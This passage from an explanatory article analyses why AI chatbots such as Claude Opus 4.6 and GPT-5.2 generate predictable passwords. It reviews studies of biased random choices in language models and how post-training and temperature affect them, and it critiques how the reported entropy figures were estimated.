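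An informal test shows another way samples can mislead. A reader commenting on *LLMs Generate Predictable Passwords* (2026), a blog post by the security expert Bruce Schneier, reported getting 50 passwords from Claude Sonnet 4.6. All began with a capital letter, as GitGuardian found for that model, but the reader could not get Claude to repeat one. The reader seems to have requested the 50 as a batch. If so, the earlier passwords were in the same conversation and Claude could avoid repeating them, which it couldn't do across Irregular's separate conversations.

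### Studies that rate LLM-generated passwords as strong

Some academic work appears to point the other way. In *Password Strength Analysis Through Social Network Data Exposure* (2025), Atzori, Caruccio and colleagues gave personal details of 100 volunteers to older models, including ChatGPT 3.5, Claude 2.1 and Gemini 1.0. They asked the models for memorable passwords that didn't contain those details directly. They then attacked 25,000 of the passwords, 250 per volunteer, with PassBERT, a program that guesses a person's password from that person's leaked ones. PassBERT guessed only 22, and the researchers concluded that LLMs can generate secure passwords.

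But PassBERT had little chance of exploiting a model's habits. Instead of leaked passwords, the researchers gave it weak ones that another program had built from each volunteer's details. An attacker who suspected an LLM would collect passwords from the same model and look for patterns. The 25,000 also included only passwords that the study had already classed as strong. The result is good evidence that the passwords resist attackers who expect human habits, but hardly any evidence that they resist attackers who expect an LLM's. Atzori and colleagues suggest that Llama, Falcon and Dolly scored lower because they tended to write repetitive or predictable passwords.

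In *Understanding Password Preferences, Memorability, and Security through a Human-Centered Lens*, Paker, Ozdel and Kasneci (2026) had 15 participants make up passwords for fictional websites. GPT-4o, DeepSeek and a specialised password model then suggested improved versions. The study rated these as stronger than the participants' own passwords because they had higher Shannon entropy.

Since a single password has no Shannon entropy, such a study must use a substitute. The usual one is based on how often each character appears within the password, so any password with no repeated characters gets the top score for its length. `G7$kL9#mQ2&xP4!w` would get the maximum score for 16 characters even if many people had received it. Paker and colleagues may still be right that the suggestions are stronger than the passwords their participants typed, since one of those was `Guru1234`, but that is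 a much lower standard than matching a password manager.

### Models released since

All these tests cover models that their makers have since replaced. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a comparable password test of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 or Google's Gemini 4.

The older results show no steady trend that could be extended to later models. In GitGuardian's sample, GPT-5 models repeated passwords less than the older Llama models, but Claude Opus 4.6, among the newest models tested, repeated them most. A new test would need only a few hundred fresh conversations per model, with the prompt and settings published, to show whether a model still produces one password far more often than others.

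## Why a language model keeps choosing the same characters

The passwords Claude Opus 4.6 generated most often differed between Irregular's and GitGuardian's samples, but both samples contain many of the same characters in similar orders. These patterns arise because an LLM writes a password one token at a time, with each token depending on the text before it.

### From scores to characters

At each step, the model processes all the text so far, including the user's request, and computes a score for every token it knows. A higher score means a likelier continuation. The scores can be any positive or negative numbers, so the software turns them into probabilities with a formula called softmax:

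pᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + … + e^(zₙ))

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, pᵢ is its probability, n is the number of tokens, and e is a constant of about 2.718. The resulting probabilities are all positive and add up to 1. (Temperature acts just before this step, by dividing every score by the same number.)

Because the formula is exponential, a small lead in score becomes a large lead in probability. If a model is choosing among the 70 characters in Irregular's set and all have the same score, each has a probability of 1.4%. If one character scores 5 points more than the other 69, its probability is 68%. With a 10-point lead, its probability is 99.7%, the same as Irregular measured for one character of a GPT-5.2 password.

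The software then draws one token by picking a random number between 0 and 1. If `Q` has a probability of 81%, `W` 15% and `P` 4%, a number below 0.81 produces `Q`, a number from 0.81 to 0.96 produces `W`, and anything higher produces `P`. The software adds the token to the text, and the model computes new scores for the longer text.

The draw is the only random step. The scores depend on the text and on the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so the same text gives practically the same scores every time. Two people who each open a new conversation and type "Please generate a password." therefore start with the same probabilities. Their draws can produce different passwords, but where one token has a probability of 99%, each person has only a 1 in 100 chance of getting a different token.

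### One password, character by character

Anthropic doesn't reveal Claude's token probabilities, but the 50 Opus 4.6 passwords that Irregular printed give a rough estimate of them. The table follows the most common password, `G7$kL9#mQ2&xP4!w`. Each row counts only the passwords that begin with the text in the first column.

| Text so far | What came next | How often |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | `G` | 26 of 50 |
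| `G` | `7$kL9#m` | 26 of 26 |
| `G7$kL9#m` | `Q` | 21 of 26 |
| `G7$kL9#mQ` | `2` | 19 of 21 |
| `G7$kL9#mQ2` | `&` | 18 of 19 |
| `G7$kL9#mQ2&` | `xP4!w` | 18 of 18 |

The probability of a whole password is the product of the probabilities along its path. Here that is 26/50 × 21/26 × 19/21 × 18/19 = 18/50, the 36% that Irregular reported.

Most of the uncertainty is in the first character. After `G`, the next seven characters never varied. The sample is small, but it puts the true chance of this continuation at 89% or higher, with 95% confidence. Only nine different passwords in the list begin with `G7$`.

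The third character depends on the opening, with `$` always following `G7` and `#` always following `k7`. The third character also determines the seventh. In all 46 passwords with 7 as the second character, the third is either `$` or `#`, the sixth is 9, and the seventh is the other symbol. The model can produce this pattern because the text it scores includes the characters it has already written.

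These counts treat each character as one token, which Irregular confirmed only for GPT-5.2. If Claude's tokens are sometimes longer, there are fewer steps, but the product stays the same.

A password's probability is the product of the probabilities of its characters, so a model can strongly favor certain characters and still rarely repeat a whole password. If the likeliest character had a 95% probability at each of 16 steps, the likeliest password would appear 44% of the time. At 80% per step, it would appear less than 3% of the time, although an attacker who knew the model could still guess most of the characters. This fits GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, whose passwords share long stretches but seldom match completely.

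### Is the weakness "by design"?

Irregular argues that developers build LLMs to predict tokens, which is the opposite of drawing characters securely and uniformly. It adds that the output is predictable "by definition" because the model sets the probabilities.

The argument from definition fails because someone can know the probabilities without knowing the outcome, as with a fair die. A password manager's code openly gives each of 70 characters a probability of 1/70, yet its passwords are extremely hard to guess. An LLM that gave each character the same probability at every step would be an equally good source of passwords if the software made each draw with a cryptographically secure generator.

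Nor does learning to predict the next token create favourites by itself. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model processes a vast amount of text and receives a penalty at each token. The penalty is −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If token i follows a certain text with true frequency qᵢ, the average penalty there is

−(q₁ log₂ p₁ + q₂ log₂ p₂ + … + qₙ log₂ pₙ)

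The average penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match the true frequencies. Suppose the training text included a long list of passwords from a generator that picks each of 70 characters with equal probability. A model that also gave all 70 equal probability would have an average penalty of 6.13 bits per character. A model that gave half its probability to one character and split the rest evenly would average 7.02 bits, so training would push it back towards equal probabilities.

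Some real models choose numbers almost evenly. In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, Ansari (2026) calculated the probability that open models gave to each number when asked for a random integer. OLMo-2-7B, tested before any chat training, gave its most likely number between 1 and 30 a probability of 4.5%, against 3.3% for an even choice. The entropy of its distribution was about 4.87 bits, out of a possible 4.91. OLMo-2-7B is an ordinary next-token predictor, so next-token prediction can produce a nearly even choice.

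Irregular is right that current chatbots are poor password generators, but the cause is the probabilities they have learned rather than the method of predicting one token at a time. In pretraining, a model learns the frequencies in its training text, and the example passwords in manuals and forum posts are not a fair sample of random strings. Developers then train the model further to give good answers, but choosing evenly among equally good answers is not normally one of their goals.

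### Biased choices of numbers, letters and colours

Researchers have measured this fault most thoroughly with numbers. In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (January 2026), Zhao, Du and Wang tested 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. They asked for random numbers from 15 distributions, including a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, bell curves and more complicated shapes. For each distribution, every model gave 1,000 numbers in a single answer and another 1,000 in separate requests.

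A model passed if a statistical test found no clear difference between its numbers and the target distribution. A random-number program would fail such a test about once in 100 tries. When the models gave all their numbers in a single answer, the best model passed on 6 of the 15 distributions and the median model passed on one. When each number came from a separate request, ten models passed on none, and the eleventh passed only on the weighted coin.

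With 1,000 numbers, a model can also fail such a test because of a fairly small bias, so the size of the errors matters too. Zhao and colleagues measured how far, on average, a model's numbers would have to move to fit the target. For numbers meant to be spread evenly between 0 and 1, the distance was about 0.01 when some models gave the numbers in a single answer, but typically about 0.15 when the numbers came from separate requests. A model that always answered 0.5 would have a distance of 0.25.

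Within a single answer, the model can balance later numbers against earlier ones. It can't do this across separate requests, which is how people normally get passwords from a chatbot.

The same study found biases in choices other than numbers. Zhao and colleagues asked six models to write medical multiple-choice questions and place the correct answer at random among options A to D. GPT-4o put it at B in 47% of questions and at D in 5.5%. Asked to describe people in coats of seven equally likely colours, Llama 3.3 made 96% of the coats green.

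Jang, Kim and Lee ran simpler tests in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (July 2026). They asked GPT-4o 200 times for a uniformly random integer from 1 to 100. It answered 42 78% of the time and used only 15 different numbers. It gave 7 in 97% of cases when asked for a number from 1 to 10. It called heads in 85% of coin flips and picked G in 47% of requests for a random letter.

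The researchers then banned the most common answers. GPT-4o never gave a banned answer, but it gave 37 in 52% of answers when 42 was banned, and 3 in 71% when 7 was banned. When G was banned, its answers were much more spread out, and the new most common letter, K, made up about 16% of them.

Jang and colleagues repeated the test from 1 to 100 on five other models:

| Model | Favourite number | Share of 200 answers |
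|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Flash (preview) | 42 | 91% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 53 | 89% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4 | 73 | 11% |

GPT-5.4 came closest to a fair choice, with 59 different numbers in 200 answers, but a fair generator would average about 87. The size of the bias also varies widely across the models in the table.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that current LLMs lack a working internal sampler, though they say their results don't prove that future models must fail. Jang and colleagues reply to this kind of objection that the model doesn't need one, because the software supplies the randomness and the model only has to supply the right probabilities. Jang and colleagues' account fits the mechanism better, since a random draw cannot add variety when one option already has nearly all the probability. They also found that GPT-4o could write out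 the requested probabilities almost perfectly, so its failure was not due to misunderstanding the request.

### What chat training does to the probabilities

A model that has only gone through pretraining is called a base model. Developers turn it into a chatbot by post-training, which usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, where they train the model to imitate example answers. Later stages raise the probability of answers that get high ratings from people or automatic checks. Post-training as a whole is often called instruction tuning or alignment.

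West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, compared the Llama 3.1 base model with four post-trained versions, each in a smaller and a larger size. They asked each model for a random integer from 0 to 10 and collected 1,500 valid answers from each. The post-trained models' answers were roughly ten or more times as far from an even spread as the base models' answers, and strongly favoured 7. The base models also gave 7 most often, but only by a small margin, so post-training seems to have magnified an existing bias.

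In the hide-and-seek game, the model chose among several hiding places, and an opponent who could see its probabilities always searched the most likely one, much as an attacker would choose a first guess. The opponent would find a perfectly random player about 14% of the time. It found the larger base model in 24.5% of rounds and Meta's post-trained version in 69%.

Ansari's paper, from October 2026, avoids the noise of repeated sampling by calculating the probability of each number directly. It multiplies the probabilities of the tokens that spell the number by the probability that the model then stops. Without that last factor, the figure for 1 would include answers such as 17. The paper measures how uneven the model's choice is by the share of probability that would have to move to other numbers to make all of them equally likely. A perfectly even choice scores 0, and the highest possible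 score for numbers from 1 to 30 is 0.967.

All 15 pairs of base and post-trained models moved away from an even choice. These four show the range:

| Model | Gap before | Gap after | Favourite before | Favourite after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.135 | 0.966 | 5 | 17 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.107 | 0.623 | 25 | 14 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.063 | 0.520 | 19 | 17 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 0.145 | 0.260 | 17 | 17 |

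After tuning, Gemma gave 17 a probability of 99.96%, which leaves about 0.005 bits of entropy. A common sampling setting that discards unlikely tokens added a median of only 0.035 to the gap, so most of the bias was already in the model's probabilities.

Ansari also separates habits that tuning created from habits it strengthened. When picking numbers from 1 to 100, base models chose multiples of 10 about 92% as often as a uniform draw would, while tuned models chose practically none, so tuning created that habit. Base models already avoided the end points, 1 and 100, choosing them at roughly 40% of the rate of other numbers, and tuning strengthened this habit until models almost never chose them.

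Base models don't reliably follow instructions, so researchers making these comparisons give them worked examples first, and the different prompts might cause some of the difference in results. The strongest evidence that tuning itself causes the change comes from Jang and colleagues, who kept the prompt the same and changed only the weights. They subtracted the weights of the base model Qwen2.5-7B from those of its tuned version, then added that difference to the base model in steps. On five tasks, the average gap from the requested probabilities was 0.20 with none of the difference in weights added, 0.29 with half, 0.46 with all of it and 0.52 with 125%.

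Other kinds of extra training didn't have the same effect. A version of Qwen2.5 with much more pretraining, largely on code, had a slightly smaller gap than the original base model. In OLMo 2, whose developers released a copy from each stage of training, the gap grew from 0.24 to 0.32 after supervised fine-tuning and reached 0.44 by the end. But the base models were not reliable either. All three that the researchers compared with tuned versions failed two tasks that required uneven probabilities over five options.

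One explanation is training with rewards. In pretraining, a model gets the lowest penalty by matching the frequencies in its text, but when each answer is rewarded separately, it scores highest by always giving the best-rated one. If graders scored one password at 0.91 and every other at 0.90, a model would maximise its average score by returning the 0.91 password every time. Jang and colleagues make this argument and suggest scoring groups of answers instead. Rewards can't be the whole cause, though, because the gap also grew in a Mistral model whose public description mentions only supervised fine-tuning.

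Samanta, Holtzman and West (June 2026) traced where the favourites come from in *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*. They followed OLMo 2 and Tulu 3 through post-training, testing them on 15 tasks such as rolling a die or picking a random prime number. They started the model's answer with each of 100 phrases, from "My pick:" to "Ladies and gentlemen, we got 'em:", and collected 2,000 valid answers per phrase.

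The base models favoured different options depending on the phrase. After supervised fine-tuning, nearly all the phrases led to the same probabilities, which closely matched the base model's probabilities after one of those phrases. Later training stages mostly made the likely options even more likely. Samanta and colleagues compare this to a liquid crystallising around a seed.

Samanta and colleagues' result seems to conflict with Ansari's finding that a base model's favourite doesn't predict the tuned model's. The number 17, for example, became more likely after tuning in 10 of the 15 pairs and less likely in 5. But Ansari used one prompt for the base models, while Samanta and colleagues searched 100 phrases for the closest match after seeing the tuned model's answers. A base model can produce the tuned model's favourite under some wording without giving anyone a way to identify it beforehand,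 and Samanta and colleagues list that prediction as an open problem.

### How much of this applies to passwords

None of these five studies tested password generation. They show that current chatbots make biased choices among numbers and, in fewer tests, among letters, coin flips, answer positions and colours. Post-training increased the bias for numbers in the open models tested. It is reasonable to infer that post-training also leads Claude to produce `G7$kL9#m`, because the model draws a password character by the same steps as a random letter. The general public can't test this on Claude, GPT or Gemini because their base models are not available. Researchers could test it on Llama, Qwen and Gemma, which have public base models, by comparing passwords from before and after tuning.

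Findings about single numbers may not carry over to passwords. Samanta and colleagues found that their pattern weakened when the model chose from 1 to 500, where later training did not concentrate probability on the original favourites as it did elsewhere, and there are vastly more possible passwords than numbers in that range. Gemini 3 Flash's number choices were also a poor guide to its passwords. Its preview version gave 42 in 91% of answers, yet the 50 passwords Irregular got from Gemini 3 Flash were all different.

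The habit of avoiding end points when picking numbers doesn't fully explain the digits in passwords either. If it did, both 0 and 9 would be rare. None of the 150 passwords that Irregular printed contains a 0, when a fair generator would have produced about 36, but every Claude password contains a 9. The missing zeros may have another cause, such as the common advice to leave out characters that look alike, like 0 and the letter O.

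Irregular's explanation for the lack of repeated characters is also a conjecture. It says Claude avoided repeats "possibly" because they look less random. West and Potts provide indirect support. They asked models for ten random integers from 0 to 10 in one answer. A fair sequence most often contains three repeats and has none only about once in 650 tries. The base models' answers also most often contained three repeats, but every post-trained model's answers most often contained none.

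People also avoid repeats when they try to be random, and Ansari cites surveys in which 1,770 people were asked for a digit and 28% chose 7. Human-written answers in post-training could pass such habits on to a model, though Ansari did not test this. Researchers could check for this in OLMo 2, since Jang and colleagues note that its full training pipeline is public. Alternatively, Claude may have no general tendency to avoid repeats and may have learned a few password patterns that happen to contain none.

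Irregular has less evidence for its explanation of the missing asterisk. It says only that Claude's use of Markdown "could be" the reason, and it reports no test. A simple check would be to ask Claude to put the password in a code block, where Markdown doesn't treat asterisks as formatting.

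## How the 27-bit and 20-bit estimates were made

Irregular estimated that a Claude Opus 4.6 password has about 27 bits of entropy and a GPT-5.2 password about 20. Anthropic doesn't reveal Claude's token probabilities, so Irregular based the first estimate on character counts from 50 Claude passwords. OpenAI reveals some of GPT-5.2's token probabilities, and Irregular based the second estimate on those for a single password. Both estimates are so far below the values for random passwords that no reasonable correction would make up the difference. But neither measures entropy accurately, and even an accurate figure wouldn't show how many guesses an attacker would need.

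### Counting characters in Claude's list

Of the 50 Claude passwords, 26 begin with `G`, 9 with `k` and 7 with `g`, while `x`, `T`, `K` and `j` begin two each. The shares are therefore 52%, 18%, 14% and four times 4%. Shannon's formula multiplies each share by its own −log₂ and adds the results:

0.52 × 0.943 + 0.18 × 2.474 + 0.14 × 2.837 + 4 × 0.04 × 4.644 ≈ 2.08 bits

A fair draw from 70 characters would give 6.13 bits. Irregular repeated the calculation for every position and added up the answers. Doing the same with the printed list gives 27.4 bits, against 98 for a random 16-character password. The second and sixth characters contribute least, at 0.48 bits each, because 46 of the 50 passwords have a 7 and a 9 there. The thirteenth contributes most, at 2.85 bits. (Seventeen passwords are shorter than 16 characters, and the 27.4 leaves them out of the positions they don't reach.)

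Adding the entropy of each position gives the correct total only if the characters are independent, and Claude's are not. The third character has 1.10 bits and the seventh has 1.32, for a sum of 2.42. But in this list the seventh character always determines the third, so the pair has only 1.32 bits, and the sum counts the third character's 1.10 bits twice.

The most common password, `G7$kL9#mQ2&xP4!w`, shows the error. It appeared in 18 of 50 answers, but would appear in only about one in 1,900 if Claude picked each character independently, with the frequencies in the list.

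The correct way to add up a password's entropy is the chain rule:

H(X₁, …, Xₙ) = H(X₁) + H(X₂ | X₁) + … + H(Xₙ | X₁, …, Xₙ₋₁)

Here X₁ is the first character, and H(X₂ | X₁) is the average entropy left in the second character once the first is known. Irregular asks in its report how each character depends on the previous ones, but its 27 bits match the total from counting each position separately. For ordinary LLM text, *Entropy in Large Language Models* (2026) calls the assumption of independence too restrictive and estimates entropy from longer and longer stretches of preceding text.

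Taking more of the preceding text into account makes a large difference to Claude's list:

| What the count takes into account | Total entropy |
|---|---|
| Position only | 27.4 bits |
| Position and the character just before | 11.8 bits |
| Position and all earlier characters | 4.0 bits |

The last figure is too low because it comes from only 50 passwords. A sample of that size can't show more than log₂ 50, or 5.64 bits, of entropy, even if a perfect generator produced it. For example, only one password in the list begins with `k7#Lm9$pQw`, so everything after that opening counts as certain, though Claude might well have continued differently in another conversation.

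A small sample also lowers the other two totals, but by less. A standard correction adds (K − 1) / (2N ln 2) bits at each position, where K is the number of different characters seen there and N is the number of passwords. This raises the 27.4-bit total by about 1.5 bits, and the equivalent correction raises the 11.8-bit total by about 1. The links between characters therefore affect the estimate much more than the sample size does, and 27 bits is probably a large overestimate of the entropy of Claude's answers to this prompt. The true value is likely closer to 12 bits than to 27, but 50 passwords are too few for a more precise estimate.

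### Reading GPT-5.2's probabilities

OpenAI's service for programmers can return the logprob (the logarithm of the probability) of each token the model writes, and of the five most likely tokens at each step. Irregular switched this on, asked GPT-5.2 for a password, and analysed the first one in the answer, `V7m#Qp4!zL9@tR2^xN6$`. Each of its 20 characters is a separate token.

For the first character, GPT-5.2 gave lowercase `v` a probability of 46.3%. Capital `V`, which the software drew, tied with `m` for second place. The tokens outside the top five had a combined probability of 18.7%. Irregular treated them as a single sixth option and calculated 2.19 bits of entropy. The first character was the least predictable in the password, and most of the others had less than 1 bit. The total was about 20 bits, compared with about 123 for 20 random characters.

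Treating the leftover tokens as a single outcome always lowers the estimate. By Shannon's rule for splitting a choice into steps, the true entropy is 2.19 bits plus 18.7% of the entropy among the leftovers. If GPT-5.2 spread that 18.7% evenly over the other 65 characters in Irregular's set, the first character would gain 1.13 bits, for a total of 3.32. If one token had nearly all of it, the total would stay close to 2.19.

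A bigger problem is that Irregular measured only one password. The chain rule averages over everything the model might have written before each character, but Irregular measured the probabilities only after the characters that came before it in that password. The total from a single run can be well above or below the true entropy, although the average over many runs would equal it, apart from the effect of lumping.

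Claude's list of 50 passwords shows roughly how much the totals can vary. Using the frequencies in the list as probabilities, one can add up the entropy along each password in the same way. The total is only 2.1 bits for `K9$mTq2&vLpX#8nR`, because both passwords that begin with `K` are identical, so nothing is uncertain after the first letter. The total is 6.3 bits for `k7#Tm9$xQ2!pL4w`. The average over all 50 is 4.0 bits, the same as in the last row of the table.

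GPT-5.2's run also seems to have been unusual. The probability that its password would start with `v` was 46%, but 44 of the 50 first passwords in Irregular's list (88%) start with `v`. The difference is far too large to be chance. The first character has 0.61 bits of entropy in the list, compared with 2.19 in the run. A different temperature or a different sentence before the password could have contributed. Averaging the logprob totals over 50 runs would have been easy and given a much better estimate.

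One of the printed figures also looks wrong. Irregular says the fifteenth character, a 2, had a probability of 99.7% and an entropy of 0.004 bits. But 0.004 is −log₂ 0.997, which is the surprisal of the 2, meaning how surprising that one outcome is. The entropy of the position also has to include the rare alternatives:

0.997 × 0.0043 + 0.003 × 8.38 ≈ 0.03 bits

Irregular may have printed the surprisal by mistake, or the probability may be a misprint for 99.97%, which gives an entropy of 0.004. The error hardly affects the total if it occurs only here. Irregular can't have printed the surprisal for the first character, because the reported figure is 2.19 bits. `V` had a probability of at most 17.5% there, so its surprisal was at least 2.5 bits.

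Entropy and surprisal are often confused in work on passwords. Bonneau points out in *The science of guessing* (2012) that entropy describes a whole distribution, while a single password has only a surprisal. Clements cites this study, which covers nearly 70 million Yahoo passwords.

### What the press compared

A random 16-character password drawn from Irregular's character set has 98 bits of entropy, and a random password as long as GPT-5.2's, which had 20 characters, has about 120. TechRadar applied both figures to 16 characters, reporting that the AI passwords had 20 to 27 bits and that a random 16-character password would have between 98 and 120. To get 120 bits from 16 characters, a generator would need about 181 different characters to choose from, nearly twice as many as a standard keyboard can type. SC Media's *AI-generated passwords pose security risks due to predictable patterns*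 repeated both ranges without giving a length.

The range also gives the impression that GPT-5.2's passwords are weaker than Claude's. That ranking comes from the methods. Counting characters position by position in GPT-5.2's printed list, as Irregular did for Claude, gives about 43 bits for the first 20 characters:

| Passwords | Method | Estimate | Random password of that length |
|---|---|---|---|
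| Claude Opus 4.6, list of 50 | Each position separately | 27 bits | 98 bits |
| GPT-5.2, list of 50 | Each position separately | 43 bits | 123 bits |
| GPT-5.2, one password | Logprobs | 20 bits | 123 bits |

GPT-5.2 scores higher than Claude when both are measured by the same method. That ranking fits the lists better, since Claude repeated itself far more often. Much of the difference between 43 and 20 bits probably comes from the links between characters, which the logprobs reflect but the position counts do not.

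### Why 20 bits doesn't mean a million guesses

Irregular explains entropy as a rough count of guesses, so 20 bits means 2²⁰, or about a million, and Gizmodo explains it in much the same way. This works for a generator that is equally likely to pick any of a million passwords, but not for one that picks some passwords more often than others.

Bonneau explains that Shannon entropy is roughly the average number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify a password, when each question can be about any group of passwords. With a million equally likely passwords, someone could ask whether the right one is in the first half of the list, keep halving the passwords that remain, and find it in 20 questions. An attacker with a stolen hash can't ask about groups, because each guess tests only one password.

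Massey (1994), in *Guessing and Entropy*, worked out how far entropy limits the number of guesses. Let G be the number of guesses an attacker needs when trying the most likely passwords first. If the entropy H is at least 2 bits, the average of G is at least

2ᴴ / 4 + 1

For 20 bits, that is 262,145 guesses. Massey also proved that entropy sets no useful upper limit on the average number of guesses. Suppose a generator returns the same password 99% of the time and otherwise picks evenly from a trillion others. Its entropy is just under half a bit, yet the average is about five billion guesses, because the rare passwords take so many guesses to find.

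Massey's lower limit does not guarantee safety. An entropy of 20 bits forces the average above a quarter of a million guesses, but a few very strong passwords can raise the average by themselves. Bonneau's example is the 2009 leak of 32 million passwords from the gaming website RockYou. More than twenty of its users seem to have had random 128-bit strings as passwords, and these alone push the average above 2¹⁰⁶ guesses. No attacker would spend that effort. Someone attacking many accounts tries the most popular password on all of them, then the next most popular, and gives up on the accounts that remain.

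Shannon entropy can overstate the work an attacker like this needs. Bonneau cites proofs that, for an attacker trying to break any given share of accounts short of all of them, some password distributions make the overstatement arbitrarily large.

GPT-5.2's list of 50 passwords contains one repeat. If the model picked evenly among a million passwords, the chance of any repeat would be about 0.1%. One repeat is weak evidence, but it suggests that some GPT-5.2 passwords are much more likely than one in a million, so an attacker's early guesses would succeed more often than the 20-bit figure implies.

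Surprisal, unlike entropy, sets an upper limit on the guesses needed to find a particular password. If a model produces a password with probability p, no more than 1/p passwords can be at least that likely, because the probabilities can't add up to more than 1. An attacker who knows the model and tries the most likely passwords first will therefore find that password within 1/p guesses. For a surprisal of 20 bits, that would be at most about a million guesses. Irregular could have calculated the surprisal of its GPT-5.2 password by adding up the surprisals of the 20 characters, since OpenAI returns the logprob of every token drawn.

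### What one guess achieves, and what a list misses

Bonneau recommends measures that match what attackers do, such as the share of accounts they can open with a fixed number of guesses, or the number of guesses per account they need to open a given share. With one guess per account, the first measure is equivalent to min-entropy. The most common password made up 36% of Claude's list, so the list's min-entropy is 1.47 bits. In the other batch of Claude passwords, which Sky News and Malwarebytes reported, the most common one made up 20%, which gives 2.32 bits.

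Human-chosen passwords are less predictable by this measure. The most common one in Bonneau's Yahoo data belonged to 1.08% of users, a min-entropy of 6.5 bits. One guess would therefore succeed about 33 times as often against accounts using Claude's answers to Irregular's prompt as against accounts whose owners chose their own passwords. However, the attacker would have to know or suspect that the owners had asked Claude in roughly those words, whereas popular human-chosen passwords work as guesses on any website.

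Min-entropy is also much easier to estimate than Shannon entropy. Bonneau shows that the relative error in a password's estimated frequency is about 1 divided by the square root of the number of times it appears. For 18 appearances, that is about 24%, or a third of a bit. Shannon entropy also depends on all the rare passwords, and Bonneau's estimate of it was still rising after 69 million passwords, while Irregular had only 50 to work from.

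The rare passwords still matter to an attacker who wants to guess more than the first 36% of passwords. Good–Turing estimation uses the number of passwords that appear only once to estimate the chance that the next one will be new. Of the 50 Claude answers, 26 were strings that appeared once. If the 50 answers were shuffled, the last would have a 26 in 50 chance of being a string not seen earlier, so the chance that the next answer is also new should be about 52%. With so small a sample, the true figure could easily be 15 percentage points higher or lower.

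Ten more Claude passwords, which Irregular collected at a slightly higher temperature, allow a small check of the prediction. Six of the ten are not in the list of 50. That is close to the prediction, although the higher temperature may have increased the number a little.

Good–Turing estimation suggests that an attacker who tried all 30 strings on the list would open only about 48% of the accounts. The raw counts would suggest that the five most common strings alone open half, since they make up 25 of the 50 answers. The first guess would open 36% of the accounts, and the other 29 would add about 12 percentage points between them. To open more, the attacker would have to collect more passwords from Claude or write a program that imitates its patterns.

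### Why strength meters rated the passwords so highly

KeePass rated Claude's first password at about 100 bits, close to the roughly 98 bits that sixteen characters give at about 6 bits each. The password contains no words and matches no format that people are known to use, so nothing lowers its score. zxcvbn's estimate of "centuries" also depends on an assumed guessing speed, which Irregular doesn't give.

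Bonneau traces this kind of scoring in password research to a 2006 US government guideline, which gave a rule of thumb for estimating entropy from a password's length and character types. Bonneau calls the approach mathematically dubious and cites studies in which such scores predicted actual cracking poorly.

How quickly a password can be guessed depends on the attacker's list of guesses as well as on the password. In 2006 Schneier analysed about 50,000 stolen MySpace passwords. Bonneau reports that three years later Dell'Amico and colleagues attacked the same passwords about a hundred times more efficiently by choosing a better word list. Likewise, an attacker who tries random strings has almost no chance of guessing `G7$kL9#mQ2&xP4!w`, but one who has read Irregular's report would try it first.

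Adding Claude's 30 known passwords to a strength meter's dictionary would catch only about half of Claude's answers to this one prompt, by the Good–Turing estimate. The mismatch between Irregular's and GitGuardian's samples suggests that the expanded dictionary would also miss most of the passwords Claude writes under other conditions.

To catch the rest, a meter would need a statistical model of the patterns. GitGuardian built Markov chains, which predict each character from the ones just before it, and used them to pick out LLM-generated passwords. A meter could similarly lower the score of any password that such a chain can easily predict. This would work only for LLMs whose passwords the meter's makers had already collected, and they would need new samples whenever a new LLM's passwords followed different patterns.

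## Whether temperature, prompts or tools can fix the problem

A strength meter can't reliably catch these passwords, so it would be better if the model wrote stronger ones. Irregular concludes that the weakness of passwords an LLM writes directly is "unfixable by prompting or temperature adjustments". But it tested temperature on only 20 more Claude passwords, and it reports no test of a prompt designed to make a model's own passwords more random. Other researchers have tried both remedies on simpler random choices.

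### What temperature does to the probabilities

Before the softmax formula turns the model's scores into probabilities, the software divides every score by the temperature, T:

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ/T) / (e^(z₁/T) + e^(z₂/T) + … + e^(zₙ/T))

For example, suppose the model is choosing among four tokens with scores of 4, 2, 1 and 0:

| Token's score | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 97.9% | 83.1% | 57.9% |
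| 2 | 1.8% | 11.2% | 21.3% |
| 1 | 0.2% | 4.1% | 12.9% |
| 0 | 0.03% | 1.5% | 7.8% |
| Entropy | 0.16 bits | 0.86 bits | 1.60 bits |

At a temperature of 2, the first token's lead over the second shrinks from 2 points to 1. At 0.5, it grows to 4. The order of the tokens never changes, so the most likely token stays the most likely. The entropy approaches 2 bits, the value for four equally likely tokens, only as the temperature becomes very high. At a temperature of 0, the formula would divide by zero, so the software takes the token with the highest score instead.

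### Claude at 0.0 and 1.0

Irregular ran its prompt ten times on Claude Opus 4.6 at a temperature of 0.0 and got `G7$kL9#mQ2&xP4!w` all ten times. This is the password that made up 36% of answers at 0.7. It is also what one would expect from the list of 50, where that password follows the most common choice at every step. (Providers' systems usually leave a little randomness even at 0.0, so ten identical answers don't guarantee an eleventh.)

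At 1.0, the highest temperature Claude accepts, the same password came up twice in ten runs, and five of the ten passwords began with `G7$k`. Irregular judged that the results did not seem significantly different from those at 0.7.

According to the formula, increasing the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 has the same effect as raising each token's probability to the power 0.7 and rescaling the results to add up to 100%. For the first characters in the list of 50, this would lower the share of `G` from 52% to about 39%. Doing the same at every step where the passwords branch would lower the share of the most common password from 36% to about 19%, close to the two in ten that Irregular saw.

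Temperature probably helped, roughly halving the share of the most common password. But that adds less than one bit of min-entropy, and an attacker's first guess would still succeed about one time in five. Ten runs are too few to determine the exact rate, which could be anywhere from about 3% to 56%, but they are enough to rule out a good generator.

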